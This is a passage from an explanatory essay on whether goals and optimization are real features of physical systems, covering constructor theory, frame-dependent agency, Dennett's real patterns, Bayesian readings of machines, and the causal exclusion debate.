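Narrowing also tends to wear out the system that does it. *Tests of constructor theory* (Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral, 2026) describes a device made of many qubits, the quantum version of bits, all prepared in the same target state. Another qubit meets them one at a time, partly swapping states with each, and gradually approaches the target. Every swap is reversible. Yet when the swaps are weak, the device can keep turning definite ("pure") states into uncertain ("mixed") ones to any desired accuracy,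 but it cannot do the same in the other direction. Marco Genovese and his team used single photons to demonstrate that this one-way behaviour is compatible with reversible laws. The device's limitation resembles that of the two-bit controller, which could set its object to 0 only as long as it had blank memory.

### End states with and without a program

Freezing and tree growth both lead to predictable end states, but they seem to do so in different ways. The biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished the two kinds of process in *Teleological and Teleonomic, a New Analysis* (1974). A "teleomatic" process reaches its end state simply by following physical laws, as when a falling stone comes to rest or hot iron cools to room temperature. A "teleonomic" process is directed by a program, which Mayr defined as information set in advance that controls the process and leads it toward an end. Examples include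 a tree growing according to its DNA and a machine running a program someone has written.

The distinction fits Flint's idea of retargetability. One can make the square-root program find the square root of three by changing a number in the computer's memory. Water has no stored description of ice that one could edit to make it freeze into a different shape.

But "by law alone" is too strong. A stone comes to rest on the ground only because the ground is there to stop it, just as the ball's path depends on the shape of the valley. A program also works only through the laws that govern the computer or the cell. In both cases laws act on a structure. In the teleonomic case, one part of the structure specifies the end and can be changed while the rest stays much the same, so the difference between the two cases is a matter of degree. A simple thermostat is a metal strip that bends as it warms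 and breaks a circuit, with a screw that sets the temperature at which this happens. The screw is either a very small program or just another part of the mechanism, and it isn't clear that it matters which.

### Does driven matter tend toward organization?

If laws can produce crystals, they might also tend to produce the more complicated structures that carry programs. In *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (2015), the physicist Jeremy England proposed a mechanism of this kind for matter that an outside source, such as light or vibration, keeps supplying with energy. Particles usually have to get over an energy barrier to change from one arrangement to another. Particles in an arrangement that absorbs energy well from the source can cross barriers that would stop others. If they then give off that energy as heat, they are unlikely to get it back and return to the earlier arrangement.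 Over time, the matter may collect in arrangements that look well suited to absorbing energy from that source.

The idea rests on a result in statistical physics. If a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T gives off heat Q along some path, then

probability of the path ÷ probability of the reverse path = e^(Q/kT),

where the reverse path also requires the driving to run backwards. A path that gives off 10kT of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. In computer simulations that Jordan Horowitz and England published in 2017, random networks of chemical reactions sometimes settled into states that drew unusually strongly on the energy source.

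This formula compares a path with its own reverse, but showing a general tendency toward organization would require comparing different destinations. An arrangement that would give off a lot of heat may be so hard to reach that the system never gets there, so England's comparison of destinations includes how accessible each one is. A system can also absorb and give off energy without having a function, as a forest fire does on a large scale without building anything. The mechanism may well explain how some driven matter becomes fitted to its surroundings, but it does not imply that all driven matter will, or that the result will contain anything like a recipe.

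Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and colleagues proposed a broader law in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023). Their measure, functional information, is Yudkowsky's measure of optimization with configurations ranked by how well they perform some function. For example, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, RNA sequences of ten letters. If 16 of them bind to some molecule at least as well as a given sequence, that is 1 in 2¹⁶, so the given sequence has 16 bits of functional information. The proposed law is that functional information increases when many different configurations of a system undergo selection for one or more functions. They apply the law to minerals and the formation of elements in stars as well as to life, and they count simply lasting a long time as a function.

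The examples show that variety and selective survival occur well beyond biology, but the proposal assumes much of what a law of steering would need to explain. It applies only where there is already selection for a function, and if selection means that configurations with more of the function survive better, an increase in function is hardly surprising. The increase isn't guaranteed either. Suppose each copy of a thousand-letter sequence gets one letter in a hundred wrong. Only about one copy in 23,000 will be perfect, so a sequence that needs every letter can disappear even though selection favours it. The law would need a further condition about copying errors to exclude this case. Counting persistence as a function also brings in things like Flint's rock on a beach, which stays in one piece but doesn't tend to return to that state if someone breaks it.

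In the more recent *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, Fagan (2026) starts from Landauer's bound on the minimum heat released when a memory is erased, and extends it to other conserved quantities, such as electric charge and angular momentum. He defines a system's intelligence as the goal-directed work it brings about per unit of information it irreversibly processes. He measures this work by comparing what happens in the system's surroundings with what would have happened if the system had been passive, so a landslide that would have happened anyway does not count.

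Without a further restriction, a match dropped in a dry forest would score extremely high on this measure, since it sets off a huge release of energy that would not otherwise have occurred. Fagan therefore adds a mathematical operation that keeps only the part of the effect relevant to a task or purpose. Someone has to supply that purpose before the calculation can start, because the physics determines only what reaching a goal requires. To support the framework, Fagan derives known results from it, including a standard equation for how quantum systems lose their coherence, and more speculatively explores a link with gravity. Even if all these derivations hold, they support the calculation of those requirements and give no reason to expect that matter will tend toward goals.

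### Laws that contain no designs

Some physicists have suspected that ordinary laws are not enough for life. In 1961 Eugene Wigner considered all the ways a quantum system could change over time without losing information, and asked what share of them would let a complicated organism reproduce. The share goes to zero as the states that count as that organism become a smaller fraction of all possible states. He concluded that reproduction would be infinitely unlikely unless the laws were tailored for it.

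Marletto (2014), in *Constructor Theory of Life*, argues that the laws of physics need no tailoring. She uses David Deutsch's constructor theory, which expresses laws as statements about which transformations are possible and which are impossible, instead of predictions of what will happen from a given starting point. A constructor is anything that can carry out a transformation and still be able to repeat it. Catalysts and car factories are approximate constructors. A transformation is possible if the laws set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately and reliably a constructor could carry it out.

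Marletto calls laws "no-design" if they don't already contain the design of living things. The definition refers to generic resources, which are simple things in practically unlimited supply. On the early Earth these included water, light, simple catalysts and small organic molecules. Laws are no-design if they meet two conditions:

- Generic resources can carry out only a few simple transformations, and only with limited accuracy.
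- Generic resources acting only on one another never produce a good constructor for anything more complicated.

Laws would break these conditions if, for example, bacteria were among the basic ingredients of matter, some force copied the atoms of a bacterium onto nearby matter, or mutations were always directed toward improvement. Taken literally, the second condition would also rule out evolution, since life presumably began from generic resources. Marletto's examples suggest a narrower reading that excludes only direct production, such as a bacterium assembling itself from a chemical soup in a single step.

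She begins with a car factory. Under no-design laws, nothing in nature makes cars, so the factory has to make them in smaller steps. If every step needed a natural process specially suited to cars, the laws would contain the design. The steps must therefore be general ones that could also go into other products, and these must break down into still simpler steps until they reach things that happen by themselves. An aluminium coating, for instance, oxidizes when left in the air. The factory also needs a recipe that specifies which steps to take and in what order, and the rest of the factory is general machinery that carries it out.

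Machinery wears out, so the factory can keep working only if something renews both the machinery and the recipe. The laws of physics don't contain the recipe, and a second recipe for writing the first would need a recipe of its own. The remaining option is to copy the recipe piece by piece, without regard to what it is for. Some copies will contain errors, and correcting an error requires a way to recognize it. If a piece could take any value in a continuous range, nothing would distinguish a slightly wrong value from the right one. The pieces must therefore be digital, with a limited number of permitted values and gaps between them, like the four letters of DNA.

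An organism that reproduces accurately has to be a factory of this kind that builds another one. It consists of a recipe, which Marletto calls the replicator, and a vehicle that copies the recipe and uses it to build a new vehicle. John von Neumann had already worked out this scheme for machines, and Marletto claims that no other scheme is accurate under no-design laws. Building from a recipe keeps faults in the old vehicle from passing to the new one. Scanning a whole bacterium and printing a copy would work less well, because without the recipe there would be no way to tell a fault from a feature.

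Natural selection doesn't need design in the laws either. Mutations are not directed at any end product, and the environment merely lets some replicators leave more copies than others. The first replicators didn't have to be accurate. In a stable environment with plenty of resources, short strands of RNA could have been enough, provided that each kind left at least one viable copy of itself on average. Marletto concludes that, besides enough time, energy and raw material, the only non-trivial requirement is that the laws allow digital information to exist in physical form.

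Marletto replies to Wigner that a rare overall change need not contain a design, because it can consist of many ordinary steps in an order set by a recipe. Wigner's reasoning would also rule out every other kind of specialized construction, including car factories. To show that quantum mechanics permits the whole process, Marletto writes out a model in qubits. The model copies each qubit of the recipe by flipping a blank qubit if the original is 1, just as the two-bit controller filled its memory. It therefore needs a supply of blank qubits, and Marletto assumes that the raw materials start in a known state of low entropy. Here too, the process depends on initial conditions that the laws cannot supply.

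The argument is about what is possible, and Marletto says it doesn't show how likely life is to arise. It is also hard to test. Marletto and colleagues suggest exposing living or artificial systems to heat, radiation or other disturbances, and checking whether those that deteriorate less contain more "knowledge", by which they mean information that helps keep itself in existence. One measure of knowledge they suggest is the capacity to correct errors. But on almost any theory, systems that correct more errors should deteriorate less, so this correlation would be weak evidence for constructor theory in particular.

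### Laws, initial conditions and structure

In the builders' chamber, the laws determine which materials can exist and how they behave, and some of the building happens through them alone. Marletto quotes the biologist George Williams, who compared organisms to a builder who lets gravity hold things in place and the wind carry off paint fumes. The initial supplies include food and a power source, which provide the low entropy that any narrowing uses up. But the laws and supplies don't determine what the house will look like. If someone swaps the blueprint before work begins, the same laws and supplies will lead to a different house.

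The blueprint is part of the chamber's initial condition, so one could say that the target was there from the start. This is less plausible for the universe because, as far as anyone knows, the early universe was nearly uniform and contained no blueprints, cells or recipes. (If the laws are deterministic, its exact microstate already determined that these would appear, but no part of it worked as a recipe for them.) The same laws later produced stars, planets and life on at least one of those planets. People who think that the laws favour organization can fairly point to this history. It could not have happened with somewhat different laws, for example ones that allowed no stable digital information.

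Nobody knows how strongly the laws of physics favour the emergence of optimizing systems, because nobody knows how often chemistry on a planet like the early Earth leads to replicators. If it does on most such planets, we could reasonably say that the laws, together with fairly ordinary conditions, make optimizing systems likely. Even then, organisms on different planets might grow into entirely different forms, because the instructions they inherit would have different histories.

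## Is a target a fact about the system or a choice of the observer?

From nearly every starting state, the builders' chamber ends up with both a house and sawdust in it, yet we call the house the target and the sawdust a by-product. Every account of optimization needs some way to pick out the target states, and it isn't obvious whether facts about the chamber determine them or we choose them.

The difficulty is greatest for a single run. Whatever a billiard ball does, we can say that it was aiming for that path and succeeded. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves a general version of this triviality problem. It considers systems that take inputs and produce outputs step by step, and calls a system's behaviour optimal if no other behaviour would make some success event more likely to happen at least once. For every deterministic behaviour, there is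 an imaginary environment in which only that behaviour is optimal, because the first departure from it makes success impossible. So we can't tell whether a system has a goal merely by asking whether its behaviour is optimal for some goal.

Whether a system meets Flint's definition can depend on how the observer groups its states, even though the definition requires the system to reach the same small target from many starting states. What counts as small depends on this grouping, or coarse-graining, and a contrived one can make almost anything look like steering. Suppose a thousand arrangements of moving billiard balls lead, ten seconds later, to a thousand other arrangements. We give each of the earlier arrangements its own name and call all the later ones "Z". In this description, a thousand states converge on one, and the table is an optimizing system with Z as its target.

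### Ten coins

The number of bits depends on the description too. Suppose ten coins all land heads, and more heads is better. If we treat the 1,024 possible sequences as equally likely, Yudkowsky's measure gives log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If we record only the number of heads and treat the eleven possible counts, from 0 to 10, as equally likely, it gives log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. For five heads, sequences give fewer bits than head counts, about 0.68 compared with 0.87.

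The lower score comes from assuming that every number of heads is equally likely, not from coarse-graining itself. Someone who records only the number of heads can still weight each number by how many sequences it covers, and ten heads then scores 10 bits again. The assumption would be correct if someone had drawn a number from 0 to 10 out of a hat and laid out that many heads, but it is wrong for tossed coins. The score is therefore relative to a baseline, which in this case anyone can check by tossing the coins repeatedly. The choice of baseline for the Toyota Corolla is much closer to a matter of taste, because there is no obvious answer to how the atoms would have been arranged if nothing had arranged them.

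### The case for the observer

Some writers conclude that goals depend on the observer. Samengo holds that entropy falls only in a partial or blurred description, and that observers create agents by choosing where to draw the agents' borders. In this view, plants grow because we count what appears each spring as the plant, but not the dead leaves that fall each autumn. Species improve because we define them by the survivors and leave out the dead. Samengo compares the observer to a photographer who chooses which plane of a scene to focus on, and concludes that purposeful agents do not exist in their own right.

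One of Samengo's examples suggests a weaker conclusion. If Maxwell's demon stopped working on weekends, an observer who treated shrinking as the gas's goal would start to make wrong predictions and would need a different model. The observer chose the system's border but did not control what happened inside it. Samengo acknowledges that the "merits are shared" between observers and the world.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues make the case more systematically in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and they adopt an account from the philosophy of biology in which agency requires four properties. They argue that each property depends on a prior choice, and that the four choices together make up a reference frame.

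- An agent has a boundary. Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which we can treat as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- It is the source of its own actions. A bird that flaps its wings seems to meet this condition, and a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not. But the verdict depends on which variables we put into our causal model.
- It has a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° fits the goal of setting the room to 20°, and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
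- It adapts. A program that always gives the same output for the same input changes what it does as the input changes, but we can also see it as following one fixed rule that never changes.

The examples show that a choice is needed each time. Abel and colleagues also call the choice arbitrary, which is a stronger claim and doesn't follow. Nobody has to use a particular map of a city, but some maps are better than others. Abel and colleagues themselves mention that one could select frames by how well they predict or explain. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof and a precise definition of a frame to later work.

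Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticize attempts to measure goals. One such measure, due to MacDermott and colleagues, counts behaviour as directed toward a goal to the extent that we can predict it by assuming that it optimizes for that goal. The standard illustration is a mouse that heads for the cheese in a maze. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or an end to being hungry. In a maze with a single piece of cheese, all of these goals lead to the same path, so we can't tell from the path which is right. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness reveals only a relation between a system and the framework someone uses to model it.

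Other experiments can separate many of these possibilities. For example, we can swap the cheese for another piece, offer the protein alone, or feed the mouse first. No finite series of experiments will leave only one possibility, since someone can always add another condition to the goal. But the same is true of scientific hypotheses generally, and we don't usually conclude that their truth depends on the observer.

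Rajcic and Søgaard also looked for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained other classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights. These classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard infer that goals are not directly encoded in the weights. This is only weak evidence that there is no fact about which task a network performs, because one could presumably find out by testing which task's examples it classifies correctly.

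### Patterns in the Game of Life

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways to predict what something will do. With the physical stance, we work from what it is made of and the laws of physics. With the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that beliefs and desires can be real even though no law of physics mentions them. On this view, a pattern is real if it lets us predict with less effort than working from the full detail would take.

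John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The rule includes nothing about movement, but one pattern of five live cells, the glider, reappears every four steps one cell further along a diagonal. After 400 steps it will be 100 cells away both horizontally and vertically. Working this out by applying the rule to every cell of a 110-by-110 grid would take almost five million updates. Predicting it from the glider's regular motion is much quicker, but fails if something else on the grid gets in the glider's way.

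Zog fails this test. Defining it requires listing a thousand arrangements of balls, and the list doesn't help predict what the next arrangement will do. Dennett's similar example is the "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but only the centre of gravity is useful in science.

Krakovna and Kumar, in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, define two of Flint's dimensions, robustness and retargetability, for patterns on Conway's grid. The setting is convenient because a pattern's basin of attraction can have a clear edge. For example, a "block" is a two-by-two square of live cells. Each cell has three live neighbours, so on an otherwise empty grid the block lasts forever. If we turn off one cell, the other three survive, and the empty corner has exactly three live neighbours and comes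 back to life. If we turn off two, the remaining two have only one live neighbour each and die.

In Conway's Game of Life, the block and the four versions of it missing one cell all turn into the block in a single step. This is possible because Conway's rule, unlike the basic laws of physics, is not reversible. We can see the convergence without coarse-graining. The block is not retargetable in any obvious way, but the Game of Life can contain computers built out of gliders and other patterns. If one of them played chess, we could predict many of its moves by asking which moves were good, without updating a single cell.

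Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, does not think that easy prediction is enough to support realism about the mind. He objects that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate, and that Dennett avoids saying exactly how beliefs relate to the physical levels. Dennett accepts some of this indeterminacy. He holds that if two rival accounts of someone's beliefs made sense of the person's behaviour equally well, no deeper fact would decide between them.

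*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data science undermines the analogy with compressed data on which Dennett relies. One difference is that a losslessly compressed file lets us recover the original, whereas "there will be a house on Friday" tells us almost nothing about where the atoms will be. It is an efficient description only for someone who wants to know about houses. The observer's interests therefore help determine the question, but they don't affect which description answers it most efficiently.

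### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the stances by calculation. Device hypotheses describe a system by how it reacts to inputs, and agent hypotheses describe it by a goal that it pursues, with occasional mistakes. Starting from even odds, they use Bayes' rule to see which kind of hypothesis makes the observed behaviour more probable.

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and what is in front of it, while an agent tries to reach one of the balloons. Each score in the table is the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability under the hypotheses, so a lower score means a better fit.

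| Path | Device score | Agent score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | over 200 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | about 940 to 1 for agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | about 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | about 12 to 1 for device |

On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned round before reaching it and went to a different one. The device score was 64.5. The agent score was 92.1 if the goal had to stay the same and 30.3 if it could change. So the path looks clearly like a device's if the agent hypotheses require a fixed goal, but clearly like an agent's if they let the goal change. Orseau and colleagues say that their probabilities are subjective and depend on the observer's background knowledge. But once someone has chosen the hypotheses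 and their starting odds, the path determines the result.

The approach also gives sensible answers for standard examples. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, which "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe as a mechanism or as something with a goal. A mechanical description of the network that chose moves in the Go program AlphaGo would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, and "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter.

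### When can a machine be read as having beliefs?

Another approach is to check whether interpreting a system as having beliefs is consistent with how its internal states change. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, start with a map that assigns a belief to each internal state. When an input changes the state, the belief assigned to the new state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives from the old belief and the input.

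One of their examples is a machine that watches a series of coin tosses and stores only d, the number of heads minus the number of tails. Suppose we read it as trying to work out whether the coin lands heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. Each head should then double the odds in favour of two-thirds, and each tail should halve them. If we read state d as the belief that the odds are 2ᵈ to 1, the machine's states change exactly as they should. A reading in which each head adds a fixed amount to the odds would fail.

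More than one reading can be consistent, however. Another consistent reading takes the two possibilities to be three-quarters and one-quarter, which makes the odds 3ᵈ to 1. With three more heads than tails, the machine's belief is 8 to 1 on the first reading and 27 to 1 on the second, and nothing inside the machine determines which is correct. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and suggest that the wider context, such as what the designer intended, might settle which reading to use.

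Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals to the reading. A POMDP is a standard model of decisions in a world that the decision-maker can only partly observe. The system's outputs must now be the best actions given the beliefs and the goal in the reading. The beliefs need not be true, because the test concerns only the system's own workings.

An observer can't separate a system's beliefs from its goals by behaviour alone. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, a system needs to succeed just once. There is a 90% chance that it has already succeeded and is in place X, where action A would bring another success. Otherwise it is in place Y, where only action B would bring success. It can't tell X from Y. Its best action is B, because a second success is worth nothing. An observer who sees it choose B might think it believes it is in Y, or that it believes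 it is probably in X and has nothing left to gain there.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that if a system can keep itself and its environment within some set of acceptable states, an observer can always interpret it as having beliefs about the environment. In this interpretation, the system updates its beliefs consistently and believes that its goal is met.

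Suppose a thermostat turns a heater on at 19° or below and off at 21° or above, and makes no change at 20°. The room warms by one degree per step with the heater on and cools by one degree with it off. We can read "on" as the belief that the room is at 19° or 20°, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20° or 21°. If the heater is on and the room is at 19° or 20°, one step brings the room to 20° or 21°. The heater stays on if the sensor reads 20° and turns off if it reads 21°, so the resulting belief is true in either case. Cooling works the same way, and both beliefs imply that the room is between 19° and 21°, as intended. But the same switching would fit equally well with beliefs about the water level in a tank.

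The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so its "belief" is always that things are fine and will stay fine. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs would change with every clue. They hold that an observer chooses the system's boundary, its goal and how it pursues that goal, but that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system. There is no agreed measure yet of how trivial an interpretation is. McGregor and colleagues note a similar gap in their own framework, which determines which beliefs and goals are permissible but not which are better.

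### Why not always use physics?

Someone might object that the laws of physics are always the better description because they fit on a few pages and apply to everything, including builders.

But we can't predict anything from the laws without an initial state, and a single builder contains nearly 10²⁸ atoms. Nobody could measure all their positions and velocities, and small errors grow quickly. A molecule in ordinary air travels nearly two hundred times its own diameter between collisions, so each collision magnifies a small error in its direction roughly a hundredfold. An error of one part in 10²⁰ would ruin the forecast of the molecule's path after about ten collisions, which take a nanosecond or two. We can still forecast that there will be a house on Friday, because the builders correct for most of the differences that we don't know about.

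A physical simulation doesn't need the exact initial state to predict that a house will be built. If we started it from a roughly correct state, the simulated builders would still build a house, even though their atoms would soon be in the wrong places. But we could trust this result only if we already knew that the errors don't affect whether there is a house, which is a fact about the higher level.

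The simulation would also take an enormous amount of computing, and the comparison between agent and device descriptions depends on whether we count it. Orseau and colleagues point out that if we ignore computing time, a device description can include a program that works out what an agent would do. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of that program to the description. If computing time counts, this limit is much weaker. In that case, they penalize the agent hypotheses, because otherwise the computing needed for planning would go uncounted and everything would look like an agent.

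A being with complete knowledge and unlimited computing power would not need shortcuts, but gliders would still move diagonally and builders would still replace missing walls.

### Subjective or relational?

A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 metres per second has a velocity of 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Velocity has no value until we choose a frame, but after that anyone can measure it. Much of the frame-dependence of targets seems to be of this kind. Once we have fixed a boundary, a coarse-graining, a set of starting states and a target set, whether the system gets from those starting states to the target set is a fact that observers can be wrong about.

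The comparison between agency and velocity is imperfect. We can convert a velocity from one frame to another by adding the frames' relative velocity, but nobody has a similar rule for agency. In physics, no steadily moving frame is better than another, whereas a description in terms of houses is clearly better than one in terms of zog. How much better depends partly on the observer's questions and computing power. Virgo and colleagues suggest that one might remove this dependence by jointly studying every possible boundary, goal and way of achieving the goal.

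We can also disturb the system and see what it corrects. The builders replace a missing wall, but nobody makes more sawdust if someone sweeps it up. Swapping the blueprint changes the house but leaves much the same sawdust. These differences between the house and the sawdust are in the chamber, whatever anyone calls the target. But they don't settle, for example, whether the builders are after the house or the pay they will get for it. To find that out, someone would have to offer them the pay without the house.

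## If the particles settle everything, what is left for a goal or a choice to cause?

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagines a computer made of dominoes. Each domino has a spring that stands it back up shortly after it falls, so waves of falling dominoes can carry signals, branch, join and loop. One such network tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone lines up 641 dominoes in a reserved stretch and tips over the first domino in the network. Loops of dominoes then check whether 2, 3 and so on divide the number. If one finds a divisor, it sends a signal down another row, the divisor stretch.

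An onlooker who doesn't know what the network is for points at a domino in the divisor stretch and asks why it never falls. One correct answer is that the domino before it never falls. Another is that 641 is prime, which Hofstadter considers the best explanation and perhaps the only one. "Only" is too strong, because this domino really would have fallen if its neighbour had. But that answer just moves the question one domino back. The answer about primes also tells us what would happen with other inputs. The domino would stay up for 643, which is prime, and fall for 642, which is even. (Strictly speaking, 641 could not have failed to be prime. What could have been different is whether the number that someone fed in was prime.)

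A builder in Flint's chamber lifts a brick because the wall needs another row, but the movement also follows from the state of the atoms in and around the builder. Even if goals are real patterns that help us predict what people will do, they might not cause anything, just as a shadow shows how someone is moving without causing the movement.

### Many ways to have one intention

A silicon chip could test 641 in the same way without any dominoes. Philosophers call a property multiply realizable if physically different states can all give something that property. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam used this idea to argue against the view that pain is one kind of brain state, since an octopus can presumably feel pain with a nervous system very unlike ours. Jerry Fodor later extended the argument to sciences such as economics. Coins, banknotes and entries in a bank's computer are all money, but they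 share no interesting physical property.

The same thing happens within a single brain. In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies discuss an experiment in which Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach. A program used these recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The recordings averaged how often each neuron fired, and very different sequences of firing can have the same average. For example, there are about 17 trillion ways to distribute ten spikes over a hundred time slots.

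An intention to reach for a piece of fruit supervenes on the firing of neurons, but it doesn't seem identical to any particular pattern of firing.

### The exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim argued that this leaves the intention with nothing to do. If N is the pattern of firing that realizes the monkey's intention on one occasion, a simple version of his argument runs as follows:

1. The intention supervenes on N.
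2. The intention and N are distinct, because other patterns could have realized the same intention.
3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The arm's movement is a physical event, and its sufficient cause is plausibly N.
4. If one property is sufficient to cause an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it also causes that effect.
5. Therefore the intention does not cause the movement.

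The third premise is the causal closure of physics, and the fourth is the exclusion principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* states the principle more broadly, as the claim that an event cannot have more than one sufficient cause. The article calls the argument the leading objection to nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical to them.

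Most versions of the principle make an exception for cases like a firing squad, in which two bullets are each enough to kill. But an intention and its neural pattern are not much like two bullets, because the monkey could not have had exactly the same pattern of neural firing without the intention. So we can't ask what the monkey would have done in that case, the way we can ask whether the victim would have died if one soldier had not fired.

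Anyone who accepts the argument has to say either that intentions are identical to physical states or that they cause nothing. But the pattern of neural firing also supervenes on the atoms of the brain, and many arrangements of atoms could realize it, so by the same reasoning the firing of neurons doesn't move the arm either. This is a good reason to examine the exclusion principle closely.

### Causes of the right size

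Stephen Yablo's reply to Kim involves a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. It sees a crimson card and pecks. The card's being crimson is sufficient for the peck, so the exclusion principle implies that the card's being red causes nothing. But "it pecked because the card was red" seems the better explanation, since "because the card was crimson" wrongly suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a scarlet one. Yablo concludes that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning specific enough to bring it about and no more specific than that.

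List and Menzies turn this into a test. A property F makes a difference to an effect G if two conditions hold:

- G is present in all the closest possible situations in which F is present.
- G is absent in all the closest possible situations in which F is absent.

The closest situations are those most like the actual one in the respects that matter. The test adapts David Lewis's theory of statements about what would have happened. Lewis held that no other situation is as close to the actual one as the actual one is to itself. List and Menzies drop this requirement because it would make the first condition hold automatically whenever F and G were both present.

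In one of their examples, a drug comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 mg, and cures everyone who takes 150 mg or more. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference, rather than taking more than 50 mg, because 100 mg would not have worked, or taking exactly 150 mg, because 200 mg would have worked too.

The property that passes the test depends on what the pigeon has learned and which other cards it might easily have seen. In each row of this table, the pigeon sees a crimson card and pecks.

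| The pigeon pecks at | Other cards it might have seen | Does red make a difference? | Does crimson? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything red | Scarlet, blue | Yes | No |
| Only crimson | Scarlet, blue | No | Yes |
| Anything red | Blue | Yes | Yes |

The exclusion principle is therefore false for some systems if causing means making a difference, since both properties pass in the last row. Where it holds, the higher-level property can be the one that wins. For the monkey, List and Menzies's conditions come to this:

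- The intention is a cause and the pattern N is not if the intention passes the test and, in at least one of the closest situations without N, the monkey still has the intention and still reaches.
- The pattern is a cause and the intention is not if N passes the test but the intention fails. This happens if some other pattern, just as close, would realize the intention without leading to the movement. It also happens if the monkey might still have made the movement without the intention.
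- Both are causes if the intention passes the test and the monkey would not have reached in any of the closest situations in which it had the intention but not N.

List and Menzies think that the first case is typical, partly because people expect causes to work in a range of circumstances. Lewis gave an example of a connection that holds only in very specific circumstances. He writes a strong letter of recommendation for someone, who gets a job that would otherwise have gone to a second person. The second person takes a job in another city, marries and has children there, and a descendant dies. Without the letter this descendant would never have lived, and so would never have died, but few people would say that the letter caused the death. Small changes along the way could too easily have broken the connection.

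This is evidence about how people use the word "cause". Experiments are needed to find out whether an intention survives changes in the neurons that realize it. Andersen's program suggests it often does, because the program predicted the movement from firing rates alone. But the program was wrong about a third of the time, and some of its mistakes may have come from details that firing rates average out.

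### What the test leaves open

Kim held that the debate concerns causes that produce their effects, which in his view is a stronger relation than making a difference. List and Menzies object that nobody has explained what production is. It can't just mean that the effect reliably follows. If a man takes a contraceptive pill, he reliably does not get pregnant, but the pill isn't the reason.

Someone could reply that a cause must pass energy or momentum to its effect. This definition is clearer, and the particles in the monkey's arm certainly fit it better than the intention does. But it also rules out many ordinary causes. The domino in the divisor stretch stands because its neighbour did not fall and so passed no energy or momentum to it.

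The test for making a difference may be too strict. If the pigeon also pecks at green cards, and might easily have seen one, then the crimson card's being red fails the second condition. The cause would have to be that the card was red or green, yet many people would still say that the pigeon pecked at this card because it was red. In *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, Jäger raises two objections to the account, builds an alternative from Yablo's earlier work, and questions whether the exclusion principle is false when applied to difference-making.

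For optimizing systems, making a difference is still the more useful notion of cause. What the builders' blueprint shows makes a difference to the house, but the exact position of each ink particle doesn't. Flint's test for retargetability is a way to find causes of this sort, because it checks whether a small change would give a system a new target. A drawing or an intention still doesn't push atoms anywhere the laws of physics wouldn't take them.

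### Can the higher level have more causal power?

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, makes a stronger claim. With Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, he argued in 2013 that the higher level can have more causal power than the lower one, and that we can measure how much more. Their measure is called effective information. We set the system to each of its states with equal probability and calculate how many bits the chosen state reveals about the next one:

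effective information = H(next state) − average H(next state, given the state we set)

As before, H is the entropy in bits.

Take a system with four states. From states 1, 2 and 3, it moves to 1, 2 or 3 with a probability of one-third each. From state 4, it always stays at 4. If we set all four states equally often, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the four, which is 2 bits of entropy. Knowing that we set 1, 2 or 3 still leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of uncertainty, and knowing that we set 4 leaves none. The effective information is

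2 − (3/4 × 1.585) ≈ 0.81 bits.

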